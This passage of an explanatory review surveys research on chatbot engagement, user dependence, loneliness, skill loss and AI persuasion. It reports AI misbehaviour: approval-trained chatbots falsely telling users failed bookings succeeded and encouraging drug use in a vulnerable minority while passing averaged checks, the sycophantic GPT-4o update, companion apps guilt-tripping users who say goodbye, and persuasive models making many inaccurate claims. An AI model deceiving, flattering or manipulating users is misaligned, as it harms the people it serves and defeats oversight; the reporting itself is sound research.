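Under the test proposed in the 2026 brief, a feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company that tests only for time spent cannot distinguish them. Allcott and colleagues say this needs more research. In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to go to trial, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their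 platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. The verdict assigned blame in that case but did not establish how much of the 48 minutes comes from design.

### Users who would rather nobody had it

People can also use a product more than they would like without any failure of self-control. A student may open Instagram every day because everyone else on campus does, while wishing that nobody did. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, and told them some of the choices would be carried out for real money.

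| Average answer from current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to give up the app alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if other participants on campus were also asked to give it up | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus, themselves included, to give it up | $24 | $6 |

Economists usually measure a product's value to its users as in the first row, and by that measure both apps look valuable. By the measure in the last row, their value is negative. Among users who wanted the app switched off for everyone, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, while fewer named addiction. As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues also asked about map apps, and only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without them.

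Sixty per cent of TikTok users attached a negative value to the app when everyone could give it up for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a temporary break from TikTok more than its abolition. The users were also college students, who are unusually exposed to each other's social lives, so the result may not apply as strongly to other people.

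Bursztyn and colleagues did not test chatbots, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to them. Conversations with an AI companion are private, so a user who quits does not miss out on gossip. The effect seems more likely with a chatbot that writes essays, because a student who would rather nobody used one may still fear falling behind classmates who do. That pressure would come from competition, so even a chatbot that never flattered anyone could produce it.

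### Training on thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. Companies have reasons to try this, since user ratings are free and raising satisfaction can bring in business. In the study, other language models simulated the users. The chatbot was a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, and the team then trained it to produce more conversations like those with the most approval and fewer like those with the least.

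Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users reacted badly when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether users really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, it acted as a therapist and learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted an excuse for them.

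Not every patient would reward that, so the team made most of the simulated users sensible and a minority "gameable", meaning that a harmful response could win their approval. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. An example with invented approval rates shows why.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
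|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Targeting gains only 1.2 percentage points, but training keeps reinforcing any behaviour that produces a gain. Anybody who checks only averages will also see almost no difference between the first and last rows. Williams and colleagues found the same in real tests, where the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users scored no worse than the original on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity.

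The main weakness is that no real person took part. The simulated patients came with background notes, which implied that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The team got similar results without telling the chatbot that these patients were gullible. Real users don't come with notes, although months of saved conversations might serve the same purpose. The finding also comes from small models from 2024, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

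### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI accidentally ran something like this experiment on the public when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

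OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

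This is the best evidence that the problem in the one-in-the-morning example occurs in a real product, since users' immediate approval conflicted with their interests. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and it did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also did not report whether anyone used ChatGPT compulsively as a result, and a few days was hardly long enough to find out. The flattery was also conspicuous, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice it if the update had affected only one user in fifty.

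### Saying goodbye to a companion

Engagement can be observed more directly in companion apps, because users often say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. They then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional manipulation.

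| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell | Carried advertising at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting that the user would miss something, claiming to be hurt, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

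To test the tactics, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds, and the other tactics held people for between 42 and 63 seconds. The reported increase in engagement of up to 14 times is large mainly because people stayed so briefly after a polite farewell. An extra 80 seconds is far from compulsive use, although someone who says goodbye several times a night might lose more time.

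Their evidence about why people carried on is more troubling than their evidence about how long they stayed. Curiosity and anger helped to explain it, and enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 people who replied after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. Staying without enjoyment after saying you want to go is close to what Allcott and colleagues mean by a self-control problem.

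Guilt did not explain the extra time either, perhaps because people feel little loyalty to a chatbot after fifteen minutes. A later paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), suggests that long-standing users would respond differently, because a companion that acts distressed gives them someone to care for as well as someone to rely on, and so two reasons to stay. De Freitas predicts that the tactics will work better on people who are more attached, which is plausible but untested.

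The audit can't show where the manipulative replies came from. A company might have written them into the companion's instructions or trained the model on data that rewarded long conversations. But a friend might say "You're leaving already?", and a model that has learned from human conversation and fiction could produce it even if nobody had set an engagement target. Users write many of the characters on these apps, and may want them to be clingy.

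### Whether longer use pays

Flourish is the most useful exception in the audit. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and it sold no paid extras at the time. It scored zero, which shows that a companion app can simulate friendship without using these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues expected this result and credit the app's purpose. With only one such app, however, nobody can separate the effect of its purpose from that of its business model or the way its developers wrote its instructions.

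The way the other five apps made money doesn't by itself explain how often they manipulated users. Chai carried advertising but manipulated users less often than Replika and Character.ai, which carried none, and this suggests advertising wasn't the main cause. All five sold subscriptions or other extras, yet their rates of manipulation ranged from 13.5 to 59 per cent.

Flat subscription fees weaken the incentive to prolong sessions, because longer sessions bring in no extra money. De Freitas and colleagues answer that subscriptions also reward engagement, because the company wants customers to keep renewing. Both points can be true, since a subscription company needs customers to renew but may gain nothing from keeping them up until three in the morning.

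Manipulation might even reduce renewals. In the researchers' final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that some participants felt angry, guilty or creeped out. These are survey answers, though, and people who threaten to cancel often don't. Needy or coercive language also drew the worst reactions, while the message that kept people longest only made them curious. A company that tracked its cancellations closely might therefore drop the coercive messages and keep the ones that arouse curiosity.

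### Whether the harm grows with capability

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested whether training on approval always produces manipulation, and whether better models always manipulate more. The researchers adapted three of Williams and colleagues' settings for 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, and whether this gap grew with model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that a larger model always had a larger gap, and −1 that it always had a smaller one.

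| Setting | Correlation between size and harm to gameable users |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists and more dangerous in the other two roles. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy one. Telling the models to act as therapists removed the link between size and harm. When the researchers also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed the clues to it from their writing style, larger models became the safer ones. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but they also seem better at detecting and exploiting a craving for validation they haven't been told about. An ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot contains many hints of vulnerability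 but few explicit warnings, so it is probably more like the advice setting.

In the therapy setting, two medium-sized models without safety training did about as much harm as the smallest models with it, so model size was not what protected users. Eshuijs and colleagues think safety training helps because the method used to train the models on ratings can reinforce only responses they already produce, and well-trained models rarely produce harmful ones. In both advice-giving settings, a chatbot could also raise its ratings harmlessly by asking the user questions. Training on approval can therefore reward manipulation, but whether a model learns to manipulate users depends on its earlier training and on the role its developers give it.

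These models are far smaller than the ones most people use, and the users were again simulated. The researchers say the pattern may not hold for the largest systems. They also found that most existing safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful, so a developer would have to test each product in the setting where people will use it.

*Rushes* (2026) presents data on the choices people make as they move through interactive stories. A simple model that used each person's past choices predicted their next one better than leading language models did. If this also holds for conversations, a company's records of a particular user could do more to keep that person talking than a more capable model would. *Rushes* acknowledges that methods for optimising engagement could serve addictive design, and condemns any use of its data for manipulation.

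## Does using chatbots make people dependent?

Simulated users can reveal how a chatbot learns to hold someone's attention, but researchers have to follow real users for weeks or months to find out whether people become dependent. The best trials so far suggest that a chatbot's design can make people somewhat more attached to it within a month. In those trials, chatbots had almost no average effect on mental health over the same period, and their effects on loneliness were small and conflicting. People who choose to use chatbots heavily tend to be worse off, but nobody knows how much of that the chatbots cause.

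### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the urge to seek it out or carry on. The two usually rise and fall together, but a long-term smoker may barely enjoy cigarettes and still crave them. If chatbots worked the same way, users would enjoy them less over time but feel a stronger urge to come back.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in 3,534 British adults. They first needed a way to make a chatbot friendlier by small, exact amounts. A written instruction such as "be warm" is hard to measure out, and users can talk a chatbot out of it. The researchers used a steering vector instead. While a language model works on a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The team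 trained another list of numbers, v, which pushes the activations towards replies that seek a relationship, with jokes, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it:

**new activations = original activations + λv**

The team made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, by varying a setting called λ from −1 to +1. At −1 the model is cold and formal, at zero it behaves as usual, and at +1 it is as warm and sociable as the experiment allowed. In a separate test, 297 people confirmed that the replies stayed coherent and became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose.

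In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

The table compares people who had the two warm versions with people who had the two cold ones.

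| Rating out of 100 | Difference between warm and cold versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm versions' lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the start and end |

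Participants enjoyed the warm versions less over time but grew sadder about parting with them, as the theory of liking and wanting predicts. They also found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. But most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal, and calling it dependence would be a stretch.

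People may not describe their own feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues also tested their behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Average rates did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions of the chatbot, and many people said goodbye even to the coldest version.

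The experiment also produced a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the dose, in this case λ. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people find a chatbot off-putting when it gushes or claims to have had a childhood. A company that trained its chatbot only for engagement would therefore tend to end up near the value of λ at which people become most attached.

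Chatbots have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another AI model score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, a little over halfway from neutral to the peak.

The researchers then looked at how each person's ratings had changed. Liking and wanting both increased for 45 per cent of participants and both declined for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the team treats as a possible sign of developing dependence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra person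 for every 11.

One in 23 is about 4 percentage points, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a cold version of the chatbot too. The pattern also depends only on whether someone's ratings rose or fell. A participant whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly would count, even if they never thought about the chatbot between sessions.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on combined measures of emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The results make an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations unlikely. A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th or 54th.

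People who discussed their emotions with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparing both groups with people who had only one conversation suggests that this gap arose because talking about policy helped, while talking about emotions had no effect. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and month-long studies. Everyone in the month-long trial used a chatbot every weekday, so the trial can measure the effect of a chatbot's warmth but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

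### Giving people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, which 981 people finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

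People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, while those who typed spent 4.4. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voices left people slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text did. The largest estimated difference was 0.11 points in emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on topics they chose freely.

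This may not contradict the British trial, in which people became more attached to a warmer chatbot. The text version in the MIT trial was ordinary ChatGPT, and by the team's count it was the warmest of the three. About 47 per cent of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves when typing. The trial therefore varied several things at once, and a chatbot with a friendlier voice can use less friendly words.

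Adjusting for time creates another problem. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the voices changed how long people talked. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen, whereas six minutes was typical with the engaging voice, so comparing these people partly undoes the randomisation.

The result that attracted the most attention was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to continue beyond five minutes. Lonely people may have more to say to a chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for someone who became lonelier during the month for another reason, such as a close friend moving away. Emotional dependence is also a reason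 to use ChatGPT more, so the link would appear even if long conversations never made anyone dependent.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that 2,539 people joined the trial, so about six in ten did not complete it. They also found that socialising fell and dependence rose most clearly among the heaviest users. Most participants used the chatbot little more than the trial required. After the first week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the effects of using a chatbot for five minutes a day, but very little about using one for five hours.

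On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, and they socialised slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, there was no comparison group to establish whether it caused either change. Holidays or the season might explain both.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, made the missing comparison by randomly assigning 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, they found no difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the players did after one week and after two, but not at the end of the study.

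With fewer than 80 people in each group, however, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its result makes a large average effect after three weeks unlikely, but it could easily have missed an effect of the size found in larger trials.

Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether the companion was habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players (62 per cent) said they had carried on playing, while 14 of the 65 Replika users (22 per cent) said they had carried on chatting. Twenty-six players and six Replika users were still doing so at the time of the survey.

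The word games formed more of a habit than Replika did. Most people who had no particular reason to want a companion stopped using it, which is evidence against the idea that anyone who tries one will get hooked. But a habit is not the same as dependence, and people can enjoy a daily puzzle for years without harm. The six people who kept talking to Replika could include someone with a serious problem, and a count of who carried on would not reveal it.

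Flattery from chatbots may affect people's social lives even when companionship with them does not. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). One group discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that flattered them by agreeing with them, another with a neutral one and a third with one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (0.20 standard deviations lower). They spent just as much time with other people.

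They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues think feeling easily understood by a chatbot makes talking to people seem like hard work. The main results compare flattering and neutral chatbots, so they support changing how a chatbot responds but don't show that people would be better off without one. Users may resist less flattering chatbots. When 500 people in a separate test tried all three styles without labels, 55 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

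### Taking the chatbot away

A trial that gives people a chatbot can't show what has already happened to those who have used one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid regular users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, as a comparison group, one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services.

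Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. Those participants also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. Two weeks after the trial, when everybody could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being, and no change in working hours.

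Most of these people (84 per cent) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not as a friend. Only about 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants explained that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. Participants mentioned turning to people in this way in about 8 per cent of the written answers, and reported little or no change in their social lives in 42 per cent.

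If that explanation is right, remedies are harder to find. A less flattering or clingy chatbot could still provide the recipe. Some of the loneliness would come from the chatbot's usefulness, which neither its makers nor its users want to remove.

The result is less certain than the paper's title implies. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and effects close to a trial's detection limit tend to shrink in replications. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may want to believe that it did them good. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn a bonus of $80 and the second less than $6. The team could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but relied on participants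 to report whether they used other assistants on their phones.

The trial is also a rough test of whether regular users can stop. Of the 263 people who completed two weeks, 214 avoided AI assistants entirely. That is a good sign for ordinary users, since repeated failure to control a behaviour is part of Goodman's definition of addiction. But the team recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so anyone who couldn't face doing that would not have signed up.

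### A year of chosen use

The longest studies follow people who chose an AI companion for themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later, even after the team accounted for how much they had already been doing both.

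People who remained heavily involved had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The researchers suggest that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human company. Their estimates of this indirect effect are small, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of chatbot use.

The study's evidence on this point is weaker than its length suggests. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. The link with human company relies on measures of chatbot use, time with other people and well-being that all come from the same final survey. A man who had recently lost his job might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, and he would fit the pattern even if the chatbot had done him no harm.

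Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the team had recruited them. The heaviest users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but couldn't correct for any others.

Much of the same team wrote *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August. They surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and read chat histories from 237 of them. Intensive use was associated with lower well-being among people who had small social networks, especially if they mainly wanted company. People who told their companions more about themselves also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in another person is usually associated with higher well-being.

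The researchers suspect that a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to painful subjects. But it is at least as likely that unhappy people have more painful things to disclose. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, suggests that the companions could be the cause, but a one-off survey can't show that.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The results suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and may become lonelier as a result. If so, simply comparing heavy and light users would overstate the harm, because it would include the loneliness that led people to use chatbots.

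Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to get round this problem by using Reddit posts. They compared what 3,451 Replika users wrote in the year before and the year after first posting in a Replika forum, and matched them with similar people who did not use companions. The Replika users' mentions of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more than the matched group's. The Replika users also wrote more about grief and about other people. In interviews with 18 users of companion apps, some described gaining social confidence and others described withdrawing.

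Matching accounts for differences visible in people's earlier posts, but not for events such as a divorce in the same month as the download. Joining a forum where people discuss their feelings may also change what someone writes without changing how they feel, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out who took part in the main studies and what the researchers compared them with.

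| Study | Users | Length | Comparison | Social result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Given a companion | 3 weeks | Word games | No difference in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Given a chatbot | 4 weeks | A colder version | No difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Given a chatbot | 3 weeks | A less flattering version | Less satisfaction with social contact |
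| Zhao and colleagues | Already used ChatGPT | 2 weeks | Stopping for only one day | Less loneliness after stopping |
| Zhang and colleagues | Already used Character.AI | 1 year | Lighter users | Heavier users saw people less |

The three trials that measured general mental health or mood over several weeks agree fairly well. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit or harm from chatbot warmth, Zhao and colleagues found no change in emotional state when people stopped using chatbots, and the MIT trial found only tiny average changes in loneliness. They disagree mostly about the effects on social life.

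Part of the explanation is that chatbots replace different things for new and established users. Ten minutes a day with Replika probably replaces other phone use. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for help, so taking it away forces a change. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell most among people who had held their accounts longest, while daily time spent on AI made no difference. This fits a habit that builds up over years, though long-standing users might differ from newer ones in other ways.

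Long-term users of companion chatbots are also a selected group. De Freitas describes research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. Guingrich and Graziano gave people Replika, and most had stopped using it within weeks. People who still use a companion after a year are those who find that it suits them or who can't stop, and a trial that picks its users at random will include few of either.

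Findings on loneliness also depend on when researchers measure it. According to De Freitas, talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, each session brings relief, but the benefits don't accumulate. Researchers who ask people how they feel just after a conversation will therefore find an improvement, while those who ask at the end of the month may find none, and both can be right. The short-term relief also gives lonely people a good reason to keep using a companion that doesn't make them less lonely over time.

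A companion chatbot could help more than nothing but less than texting a stranger, so the choice of comparison can reverse a study's conclusion. De Freitas mentions a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion did better than students without the app. In another study, people who texted a chatbot every day got less relief from loneliness than people who texted a randomly chosen student or other peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

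A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If one user in twenty became lonelier by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.10 standard deviations, and a trial the size of the Replika trial would probably not detect it. The small average effects are reassuring about the typical user, but they can't rule out serious harm to a minority, including the rare severe cases that have reached the courts.

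The trials suggest that chatbots can increase attachment, and that companies can influence how much by changing the chatbots' tone. The evidence that chatbots cause lasting loneliness is weaker, and the best of it concerns people who use AI mainly for work. None of these studies included diagnoses, so they can't resolve the dispute over the word "addiction".

### Loss of skill

Dependence can also mean losing abilities, and randomised trials show a clearer short-term effect here. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading. In the first trial, participants practised fractions with or without GPT-5, then solved three more problems alone. Those who had used AI got 57 per cent right, compared with 74 per cent for the others, but the way the team excluded weak participants had favoured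 the group without AI. After they corrected this in a second trial, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, or 0.20 standard deviations. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less motivated. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar gap in logic puzzles, where people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.4 items a minute unaided and the rest solved 3.9. Missing a quarter of an hour of practice is very different from losing professional skills, and the evidence from working life is weaker. In the colonoscopy study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent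 afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed, that only 19 doctors took part, and that other measures of their performance did not fall significantly.

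## How far AI can change what people believe and choose

People who rely on a chatbot for answers give whoever controls it a chance to influence them. In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes can shift political opinions considerably, and recent models do this better than champion debaters. But in a large field test, a chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks had almost no effect, partly because politics rarely came up. That result is less reassuring about personal advice, because users bring up personal matters themselves.

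### Telling manipulation from persuasion

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot about his savings and then moves half of them into a risky fund. A researcher who records only the transfer, or only a change in his answers to a questionnaire, can't tell whether he heard good reasons or fell for a trick.

To handle this, some researchers give the chatbot a goal hidden from the participant, some check whether its claims are true, and others offer participants a choice in which some options are plainly worse for them. None of these methods is enough by itself, because a chatbot can pursue a hidden goal with honest arguments, make a false claim by mistake, or give bad advice with no hidden goal.

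*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) counts the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and separately measures whether people change their minds.

### Persuasion by quantity of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which also checked claims for accuracy. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved about 9 points towards the position the model argued for, compared with people who had no such conversation.

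The table shows what made the models more persuasive and what happened to the accuracy of their claims.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Rose, among models with the same later training |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Sending whichever reply a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
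| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | 16 points fewer accurate claims, for the newer GPT-4o |

Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points, surprisingly little given how much people worry about it. But the models had little more than each person's opinion on the issue, demographic details and politics. An assistant with access to months of someone's private conversations would have much more information to use.

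Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by 15.9 points. Its conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate.

David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The researchers tested this by telling one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an advantage from lying.

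It is hard to say whether this kind of persuasion is manipulative. The models gave reasons, as honest persuaders do, but nobody can check 22 claims during a short chat, and six or seven of those claims would have been false.

Chatbots can also change people's views of election candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a model that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the American experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Political video adverts usually have a smaller effect. Here too, a model that had to argue without facts persuaded far fewer people. *AI chatbots can persuade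 voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the chatbots made less accurate claims when they supported right-wing positions.

More recent models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 in a series of experiments. In one, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped to choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

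The debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do so, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the trained debaters. This suggests that its advantage came from how much it wrote, and that the advantage might be much smaller in a spoken conversation.

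AI changed people's behavior as well as their answers on rating scales. In another of the experiments, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

### Chatbots with hidden goals

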